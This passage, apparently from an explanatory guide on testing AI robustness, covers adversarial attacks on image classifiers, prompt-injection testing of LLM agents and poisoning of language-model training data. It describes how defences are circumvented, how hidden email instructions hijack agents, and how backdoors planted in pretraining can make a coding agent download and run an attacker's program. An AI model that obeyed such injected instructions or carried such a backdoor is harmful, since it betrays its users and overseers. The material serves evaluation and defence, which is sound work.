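In the inner problem, the attacker picks the most harmful allowed change $d$ for each example, and in the outer problem, the developer adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss.

For the two-feature classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution because the worst score is $g(x)-0.15(|w_1|+|w_2|)$. A second classifier, $3x_1-1.3$, ignores $x_2$. Both give the input (0.6, 0.4) a score of 0.5, so their ordinary loss on this example is the same. But an attacker can lower the second classifier's score by only 0.45, to 0.05, so it still classifies the input correctly. Its worst-case loss is 0.67, compared with 0.83 for the first, so adversarial training favours the second classifier. If $x_2$ was useful on other inputs, dropping it reduces clean accuracy somewhat.

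No such formula exists for a neural network, so the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images, then updates the weights using the altered images. Gonçalves and colleagues used ten PGD steps per batch. Each step requires about as much computing as an ordinary training update, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

Training with one-step attacks takes much less computation, but the network may learn to resist only the one-step attack. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and it cannot be detected from clean accuracy. With perturbations limited to 16/255, one of the fast methods in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* produced a model with 74.61% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

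### Defences that hide the gradient

Suppose the developer of the two-feature classifier rounds each feature to two decimal places before computing the score. A very small change to an input then usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. A tester would record a failed attack, yet (0.45, 0.55) still fools the classifier. Researchers call this gradient masking, since the defence hides the gradient without removing the weakness.

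Gradients can also vanish by accident. Multiplying the classifier's score by 1,000 leaves every answer the same but shrinks the gradient at (0.6, 0.4) to around $10^{-214}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that trained classifiers for voting data were often so confident that their gradients vanished, and that a modified DLR loss overcame the problem.

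Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was. They re-tested nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness, and none with a proof. Seven hid the gradient, and the team had a way round each cause:

- Some defences used rounding or other operations with no usable gradient. The attackers ran the defence normally but computed the gradient as if a smooth stand-in had replaced the operation. In the rounding example, pretending that the rounding isn't there restores the right direction at once. The technique is called BPDA, for backward pass differentiable approximation.
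- Some altered the input at random. The attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws.
- Some passed the input through a long chain of computations in which the gradient faded away or exploded. The attackers searched over a different variable that avoided the chain.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) tested nine defenses, seven of which hid the gradient that many attacks use. Its attacks fully circumvented six of the seven and partly circumvented the other. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of them and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the rest. Of the two defenses that did not hide the gradient, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by up to about 8/255 of its range, and the attacks did not contradict its developers' claims. A variant of adversarial training kept 15% at half that limit.

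Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of researchers who tested their own defences with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then re-tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented every one. They had picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so this is not a failure rate for the whole field. But independent reviewers had accepted all thirteen. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

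One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which signals are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is useful only over a very short distance. The defence's developers had reported 50.0% robust accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the abrupt changes by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of each image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have done much better, so adding k-Winners-Take-All made the model less robust.

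Another defence tried to detect attacks by adding noise to each image and measuring how the class scores changed, and was supposed to catch 71.4% of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that it could detect images made with PGD because the model was abnormally confident on them. They instead altered each image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, even under added noise, and the detector caught none of these images.

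Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences they tested, and they conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AutoAttack therefore can't replace step 5 of the procedure.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a hidden gradient:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
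- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the input without limit.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger limit does not make the attack more successful.

A gradient attack is not working properly if it succeeds less often than a black-box attack, or if it fails on some inputs even with no limit on how much it can change them. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and an attacker with no limit can replace a cat with a dog. A large finite limit can also reveal the problem. One of the thirteen defences still classified some handwritten digits correctly under a PGD attack with a limit of 0.5 per pixel, even though, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that limit lets an attacker turn every digit into the same grey square.

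Signs of hidden gradients still appear in recent work. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, held up against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined a defence that randomises its inputs and found that two existing tests would have exposed its hidden gradients. One test plots the loss around an image. The plot was full of spikes but became much smoother when the researchers switched off the randomness.

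Any of these signs is a good reason to reject a robustness figure, but their absence is much weaker evidence that the figure is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, even though some defences hide their gradients without showing these signs. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete.

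### Current scores on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of image classifiers designed to resist attacks. Its organisers test the classifiers with AutoAttack. They generally admit only models that have usable gradients, always give the same answer for the same input, and run no search while classifying. These rules exclude most of the kinds of defence that Athalye and colleagues defeated. The organisers also welcome better attacks, and rank each model by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

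The top model on CIFAR-10 dates from 2024 and is by Bartoldson and colleagues, who used adversarial training with 300 million additional synthetic images. MeanSparse, also from 2024, is an add-on that suppresses small variations in the internal signals of an adversarially trained model. The table gives accuracies for a limit of 8/255, as of April 2026.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Best known attack (%) |
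|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 94.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| The same model with MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |

Robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 points since 2018, but an attacker can still cause the best model to misclassify about 26% of test images by making changes that people rarely notice.

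*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 snapshot of 186 models from the leaderboard, puts the MeanSparse model first because it ranks them by the AutoAttack figure alone. A tailored attack using BPDA reduces that model's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without MeanSparse. The apparent gain also disappears under the tailored attack for two other networks on RobustBench. Accuracy is 71.07% without MeanSparse and 68.94% with it for a CIFAR-10 network, and 42.66% without and 42.25% with it for a network on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes.

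ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the leaderboard uses a smaller limit of 4/255. Bunzel's top model on ImageNet has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It too uses MeanSparse, so a tailored attack may well lower its robust accuracy.

The newest model in Bunzel's snapshot dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the Bartoldson model as first on CIFAR-10 in June 2026. But the leaderboard does not include every result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, also from 2024, reports that a very large network trained on web images scored well above the earlier ImageNet records under AutoAttack. The top entry a buyer sees is therefore the best result that the organisers have listed, which may be lower than the best anyone has achieved.

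### From image benchmarks to deployed systems

These benchmarks make defences easy to compare because each faces the same images, limit and attacks. They also expose bad defences with little effort. But a high score applies only to the kind of change tested, as the repainted digits showed. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average had improved.

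A classifier can score well on robustness tests and still sort pictures differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers, the best of which had 62.3% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, such as whether a picture showed a lion or a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched a person's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it about 86% of the time.

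The 50% average is weak evidence against the classifiers because the design guarantees it. Each picture's two labels come from different classifiers, so the two classifiers' rates of agreement with people must add up to 100%. The result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

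*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) tests a defence for malware detectors that stores input values at lower precision. Gradient attacks succeeded 31.2–37.2% of the time. Of the black-box attacks, Square Attack succeeded 24.3% of the time, with an average of 2,847 queries, and HopSkipJump, which sees only the model's final decisions, succeeded 18.7% of the time, with an average of 1,923. The paper presents the consistency of these results as a sign of genuine robustness. The black-box attacks' lower success rates are encouraging, but reducing precision is a form of rounding, which can hide gradients, and Popovic and colleagues' objection applies here too.

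Even if the figures are right, a malware author who has full knowledge of the detector and tries ten different malicious files could expect to get about three past it. Limiting queries would hinder an author who can only submit files to an online scanner, but not one who has a copy of the detector.

Meyers's doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), which is mostly about evasion attacks, concludes that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how systems perform against real adversaries. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) states that adversarial training scales poorly with model size, which is a practical obstacle for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

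## Testing language models and agents against hostile text

Tests of image classifiers use an agreed limit on how much an attacker can change a picture, and each picture has a correct label. Text has no such limit, because an attacker can write anything. The output is also harder to score, because it may be free prose or, if the model is running as an agent, an action. An agent is a language model that carries out a user's request in a series of steps, using tools such as email, a browser or a bank account. If an agent follows an attacker's instructions at one step out of twenty, it can send away money or private files, then finish the user's task correctly and leave no sign to the user that anything went wrong.

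### Direct attacks and prompt injection

In a direct attack, the user is the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as a user's attempt to get around the model designer's intentions, usually to obtain harmful content. In prompt injection, the user is honest and a third party tries to make the model act against the user's interests. Some sources call both injection, "direct" when the hostile text comes from the user and "indirect" when it comes from a web page, email or file.

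Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. An agent that follows the instruction while summarising the inbox leaks those messages, and the attacker can send the same email to a thousand people. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed to this kind of attack.

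The attack is possible because the user's request and the stranger's email both reach the model as text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

Direct attacks and prompt injection need separate tests. To test direct attacks, the tester plays the user and tries to obtain something the developer has forbidden. To test prompt injection, the tester gives the agent an ordinary request and attacks only through text an outsider could write, such as a single email in a full inbox.

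### What free text makes harder

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued that security problems with language models are harder than older security problems in machine learning.

Attacks on language models are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. Researchers who test language models almost always allow any input, so they lack the common limit that made image defences easy to compare. The attacker's goal is also vaguer, because people disagree about which answers are harmful. Some apparent successes are trivial, as when a model repeats a harmful passage that the user supplied.

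Language models are harder to defend against hostile text than image classifiers are against altered images. Gradient attacks such as PGD work much less well on text, because words can't be changed by small amounts, and people still find better attacks than programs do. Developers therefore lack a strong automatic attack to test against or train on. They also can't prove that a defence resists every possible attack, because the set of possible attacks isn't defined.

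They are harder to evaluate. Researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and Rando and colleagues list three faults in this method:

- The judge is less accurate than a person. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless.
- An attack that fools the model may also fool the judge.
- A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge will score well, because the filter and the judge miss the same things.

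Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test may be testing a different system.

Rando and colleagues set out some opposing views. One is that the older problems were easier only because they were toy problems, and that researchers now study attacks that matter. This may be true, but it doesn't make the results easier to measure. Another is that jailbreaks are simpler to prevent in principle, because the developer has to prevent one kind of behaviour everywhere, whereas a classifier has to be right about every input. A third is that a system with several imperfect safeguards may fail rarely enough to be acceptable, though that depends on how often the attacker can try.

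The argument applies less to an agent's actions than to a chatbot's answers. People may disagree about whether a paragraph is harmful, but a program can check whether the agent paid €500 into the attacker's account. Testing for unwanted actions therefore avoids much of the trouble with definitions and judges. But strong attacks are no easier to find, so a low attack success rate may still mean only that the tester didn't search well.

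### A test procedure

A tester can adapt the procedure for classifiers as follows:

1. List the places where the attacker can put text, such as incoming email or product reviews, and decide how many attempts to allow.
2. Choose tasks that users would really give the agent and goals that an attacker would really have. Write a check for each one that decides whether it happened.
3. Run the tasks without any attack and record the share that the agent completes.
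4. Combine each task with each attacker goal and make repeated attempts. Record how often the attacker succeeds at the first attempt and within 10, 100 or more, and how often the agent still completes the user's task.
5. Let the attacker adapt, with knowledge of the defence and of the agent's earlier responses. Use skilled people as well as programs.
6. Report the results for each goal, along with the model version, the active safeguards and the number of attempts.

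Step 3 matters because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Testers are unlikely to find a backdoor with this procedure because they don't know the trigger.

### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, automates most of these steps. It simulates a bank, a travel agency, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. Each setting has its own tools and invented data. The agent reads and changes these data, so sending an email adds a message to the simulated outbox.

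The first version has 97 user tasks, such as counting the appointments on a given day or paying a bill. It also has 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting:

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
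| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each test case, the software places the attacker's text where an outsider could have written it and the agent will read it during the task. It then runs the agent and uses two fixed programs to inspect the data afterwards. One checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and the other checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided language-model judges because an injection that works on the agent could also work on the judge.

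AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted. The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The last two need not add up to 100%, because an attack may confuse the agent so badly that it achieves neither the user's goal nor the attacker's.

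A low attack success rate can also mean that an agent isn't capable of carrying out the attacker's task. In the 2024 experiments, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed at the task even after accepting the attacker's instruction. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests. If an agent can't make a bank transfer when its user asks for one, its failure to make one for an attacker isn't evidence of security.

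AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations of task and goal. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer and more open-ended tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. *StepGuard* (2026), which uses both, notes that AgentDyn also includes helpful instructions from third parties. An agent can't do well on AgentDyn by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document. The same is true of office work, where a colleague's email often explains how to do the job.

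### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. The calculation for the card thief's five attempts works for any number: if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% over ten attempts, 63% over 100 and 87% over 200. A safeguard that stops 99% of attacks is therefore weak protection against someone who can send a hundred emails.

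Attempts are rarely independent, though. Imagine two agents that each face 100 test cases and have an average attack success rate of 1%. For the first agent, every case has a 1% chance of failure at each attempt. The second agent always fails on one case and never on the others. After 100 attempts at every case, the attacker will have succeeded in about 63 cases against the first agent and in only one against the second. If case $i$ has its own success probability $p_i$, the expected share of the $n$ cases in which the attacker succeeds within $k$ attempts is

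$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k.$$

This is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average rate, and it can be much lower, so a tester has to make the repeated attempts rather than calculate it from a single-attempt average.

In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, a single attack on the model while it operated a computer through its graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others. With safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. A single success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore be anything from 0% to 78.6%, depending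 on the setting, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

If an attack fails in all of $n$ independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about $3/n$. After 100 failures, the true rate could still be 3%, and an attacker who made another 100 attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

### Attackers that learn from failure

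The formulas assume that the attacker learns nothing between attempts, but a real attacker can read the agent's response and improve the next attempt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much this matters by having language models attack one another.

Their benchmark has 21 scenarios. In each, the defending model has a job, such as assessing a supplier, reviewing code or drafting replies to customers, and the attacking model controls one part of the input. A program checks whether the defender's output breaks a rule, for example by approving a purchase that it should have rejected. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and can see its earlier attempts, the defender's responses and the scores. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones, like an agent that opens each email in a new session.

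Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. There were five battles for every scenario and pair of models, 945 in total. The table gives the share of battles that the attacker won against each defender, first under the main scoring rule and then under a broader one that also counts forbidden information in places the main rule does not cover.

| Defender | First round only | Within 15 rounds | Within 15 rounds, broader rule |
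|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% | 22.2% |

A tester who stopped after one round would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the three. The success rate was still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues stopped to save computation. (In their abstract for the ICML conference, Jain and colleagues give a slightly different 15-round range, 8.3–19.0%.)

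The increase doesn't by itself show that the attackers learned anything. Each defender faced 315 battles, and zero successes in the first rounds is compatible with a true success rate of almost 1% per round, which would give about 13% over 15 independent rounds. A separate experiment on three scenarios provides better evidence of learning. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 battles, while those who could not won none of 36, although they too had 15 attempts. The samples are small, but a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

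Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest attack success rate under the main scoring rule, but GPT-5.4 has the lowest under the broader one. Some of the extra successes that the broader rule counts are only repetitions of text the attacker supplied, as when a refusal quotes the forbidden item, so it isn't more accurate in every case. Fixed checks avoid the faults of language-model judges, but someone still has to decide what counts as a breach.

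Averages also hid large differences between scenarios. In one scenario, the defender had to keep an earlier user's password secret. When Jain and colleagues repeated it with more battles, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 30 of 60, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In another, the defender had to decide whether to accept a research paper, and Gemini failed in 26 of 60, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Claude in none. A company that wants an agent to handle passwords would learn little from the overall ranking.

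Results depended as much on the attacker as on the defender. As attackers, Claude Opus 4.6 won 16.8% of its battles and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%. Jain and colleagues note that models sometimes refuse to write attacks, so these rates may understate what a determined person could do. The three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, though with three times as many battles.

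Many developers would prefer to reuse a fixed list of known attacks because it is cheaper, but a list recorded against one model can make another look much safer than it is. Jain and colleagues replayed recorded attacks from 62 battles that the attacker had won. The recordings worked in 67% of trials against the same model and 12% against the other two. Even against the same model, attacks that had already succeeded failed in about a third of trials, so testers should run each attack several times.

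A fixed list of attacks is a particularly poor test of a defence that was designed with that list in mind. Nasr and colleagues found that most of 12 published defences failed against adaptive attackers, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. Adaptive attacks had also broken many earlier defences for image classifiers.

Some defences help with particular weaknesses. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In the paper-reviewing scenario they fell from 13 to none out of 45, but in the password scenario they stayed at 18 out of 45. The attacker did not know about the new paragraph in advance, and might have done better if it had.

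The software around a model also affects how well an agent resists attack. In an open competition, contestants wrote their own defensive software for the same model, gpt-oss-20b, and attack success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defences. A test result therefore applies to the model and its software together, so a buyer who puts the same model into different software needs a new test.

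The main weakness of *Adaptive Adversaries* is that its defenders had no tools. They wrote down decisions that no system carried out, whereas an agent in AgentDojo has to find the right tool and use it correctly, which is closer to real work. However, *Adaptive Adversaries* simulates a persistent attacker more closely, and a thorough test needs both tool use and persistent attacks.

### Figures from the laboratories

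AI companies now publish some prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to figures OpenAI released on October 7, 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 also rarely failed against direct attacks and failed more often when the attack came through tools or outside content.

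The failure rates are 0.01% by the direct route and 2.87% by the indirect one, a difference of almost 300 times. If these are rates for single, independent attempts, an attacker with 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of success by the direct route and a 95% chance by the indirect one. If the 2.87% already allows for many attempts at each case, the chance by the indirect route is much lower, so a resistance figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it covers.

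Anthropic's cards have been more specific about attempts. Digital Applied (2026), citing the June 2026 card, reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts at each scenario. A buyer should still ask whether the percentage counts scenarios or individual attempts. The agent is very hard to attack if 200 attempts produced a success in only 0.41% of scenarios. But if 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded and they were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time.

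For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic used a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its 37 scenarios are based on attacks from public competitions, and the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. Having people write the attacks and an outside company run the test is a clear improvement on a developer's own list. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on this benchmark, and OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a buyer can't tell from such comparisons how often attacks succeed.

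Anthropic also describes two safeguards outside the model. One inspects incoming content for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take, so an attack has to get past both. If each misses 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but as many as 10% could when they tend to miss the same attacks. The tester therefore has to attack the two together, since their separate scores don't determine how many attacks get past both.

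These results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, less than six weeks after the GPT-6 Sol figures. A buyer who switches to the newer model needs its results.

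## Checking for poisoned data and backdoors

Testers can alter a picture or hide instructions in an email and see whether the attack works, but to find a backdoor they have to discover an attack that somebody else has already made. If the trigger is three particular words in a row, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and a tester who tries a million at random has a one in 125 million chance of finding it.

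The tester could ignore the trigger and measure the effect of the suspect data by training the model once with them and once without. Nelson and colleagues did roughly this for single emails, because retraining a spam filter takes little computation. Retraining a language model takes far more. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, needed about nine hours on four servers to train one model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) on about 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model ten times larger, trained on five times as much text, would therefore take about 19 days on the same servers, and the result would apply to only one batch of suspect data.

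Developers therefore combine less demanding checks. They trace where the data came from, filter it, plant known poison in trial runs, scan the trained model, and train the model further on clean data.

### Origin and integrity

An origin check establishes who supplied a file, and an integrity check establishes whether anyone has changed it since. To make an integrity check possible, the publisher posts a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if any part of the file does. The developer computes the hash again after downloading the file and compares the two. This detects a file that someone swapped in transit, but not poison that was already in the file when the publisher computed the hash.

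Some web datasets contain lists of page addresses rather than the pages themselves. Graf and colleagues describe work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and put new content there. Checking each page against a hash recorded when the list was made would reveal the change, but not a malicious comment that someone had posted on the page before then.

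Graf and colleagues estimated how often such comments would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments with test text in their own copies of the pages and ran the standard processing. The test text survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives

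$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013,$$

or 0.13% of crawled pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set. The estimate may be too high, because some websites block automated comments in ways the scan could not detect, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser. Advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, turned out not to reach the training data at all, because the crawler saves the page before the advertisement loads.

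A developer who tracks where each part of a web page came from can use that information to guard against poisoned data. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors have added.

Downloaded models need the same scrutiny as data. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can both lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Integrity checks help little when the supplier has changed the model on purpose. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals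 uploaded most of these models, and all of them differ from the originals, so a hash mismatch doesn't show whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

### Filtering the data

Most filters for web text are designed to detect poor quality, not attacks. The ones that Graf and colleagues used apply rules on length and repetition, discard pages that don't appear to be in English, and score the remaining pages for quality. These filters discarded poisoned pages only because they discard most web pages. They removed about 94% of the pages with planted comments and about 93% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, and the difference was not significant.

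Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed the signal from unnatural-looking poison, such as gibberish, but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims written as ordinary statements.

A filter has to catch almost all of the poisoned documents. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor and an attacker has placed 10,000, a filter that removes 97% still leaves 300. Developers of large models can filter strictly, since wrongly discarding 1% of a billion pages does them little harm. But strict filtering helps only if the poison looks more suspicious than ordinary text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compared two kinds of poison and found that the one resembling ordinary prose was both harder to filter and more effective. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026),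 in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, likewise found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned (inclined to act against its developers' intentions).

### Planting poison on purpose

In a poisoning trial, the developer adds known poison to the training data and tests the resulting model with the known trigger. This removes the main difficulty, because the tester knows what to look for. A trial shows how much poison the training process tolerates and whether the filters and scanners detect it, but not whether someone else has poisoned the real training data.

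Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report the largest set of trials in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models trained on much more clean text. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all.

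The planted behaviour was harmless. After a trigger phrase, the model was to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th token. A perplexity of 200 means that the text is about as unpredictable as a series of random picks from 200 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The table gives the results for 250 poisoned documents and the usual amount of text. The last column comes from a chart that Anthropic published with the study, so its figures are approximate.

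| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, were enough to create a backdoor at every model size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough at any size. A poisoning budget stated as a percentage would therefore have been misleading. A developer who had found 0.001% harmless in a small model might have accepted the same share in the 13-billion-parameter model, where it would have been more than six times the amount in the table.

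Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The pattern also held when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training on selected examples. That backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and it worked about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

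The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from tests of backdoors that make a model produce gibberish. The models had up to 13 billion parameters and were tested straight after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from web text. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

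### A backdoor that survives later training

Hu and colleagues tested that a year later with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model in three further stages on clean data to make it an agent that carries out requests by typing commands on a computer. They counted the attack as successful if the agent issued a command to download and run the attacker's program.

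One type of trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary kind of folder name that could occur in the user's own request. The team ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one run produced the malicious command. The table gives the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded after all the clean training.

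| Parameters | Ordinary folder name | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

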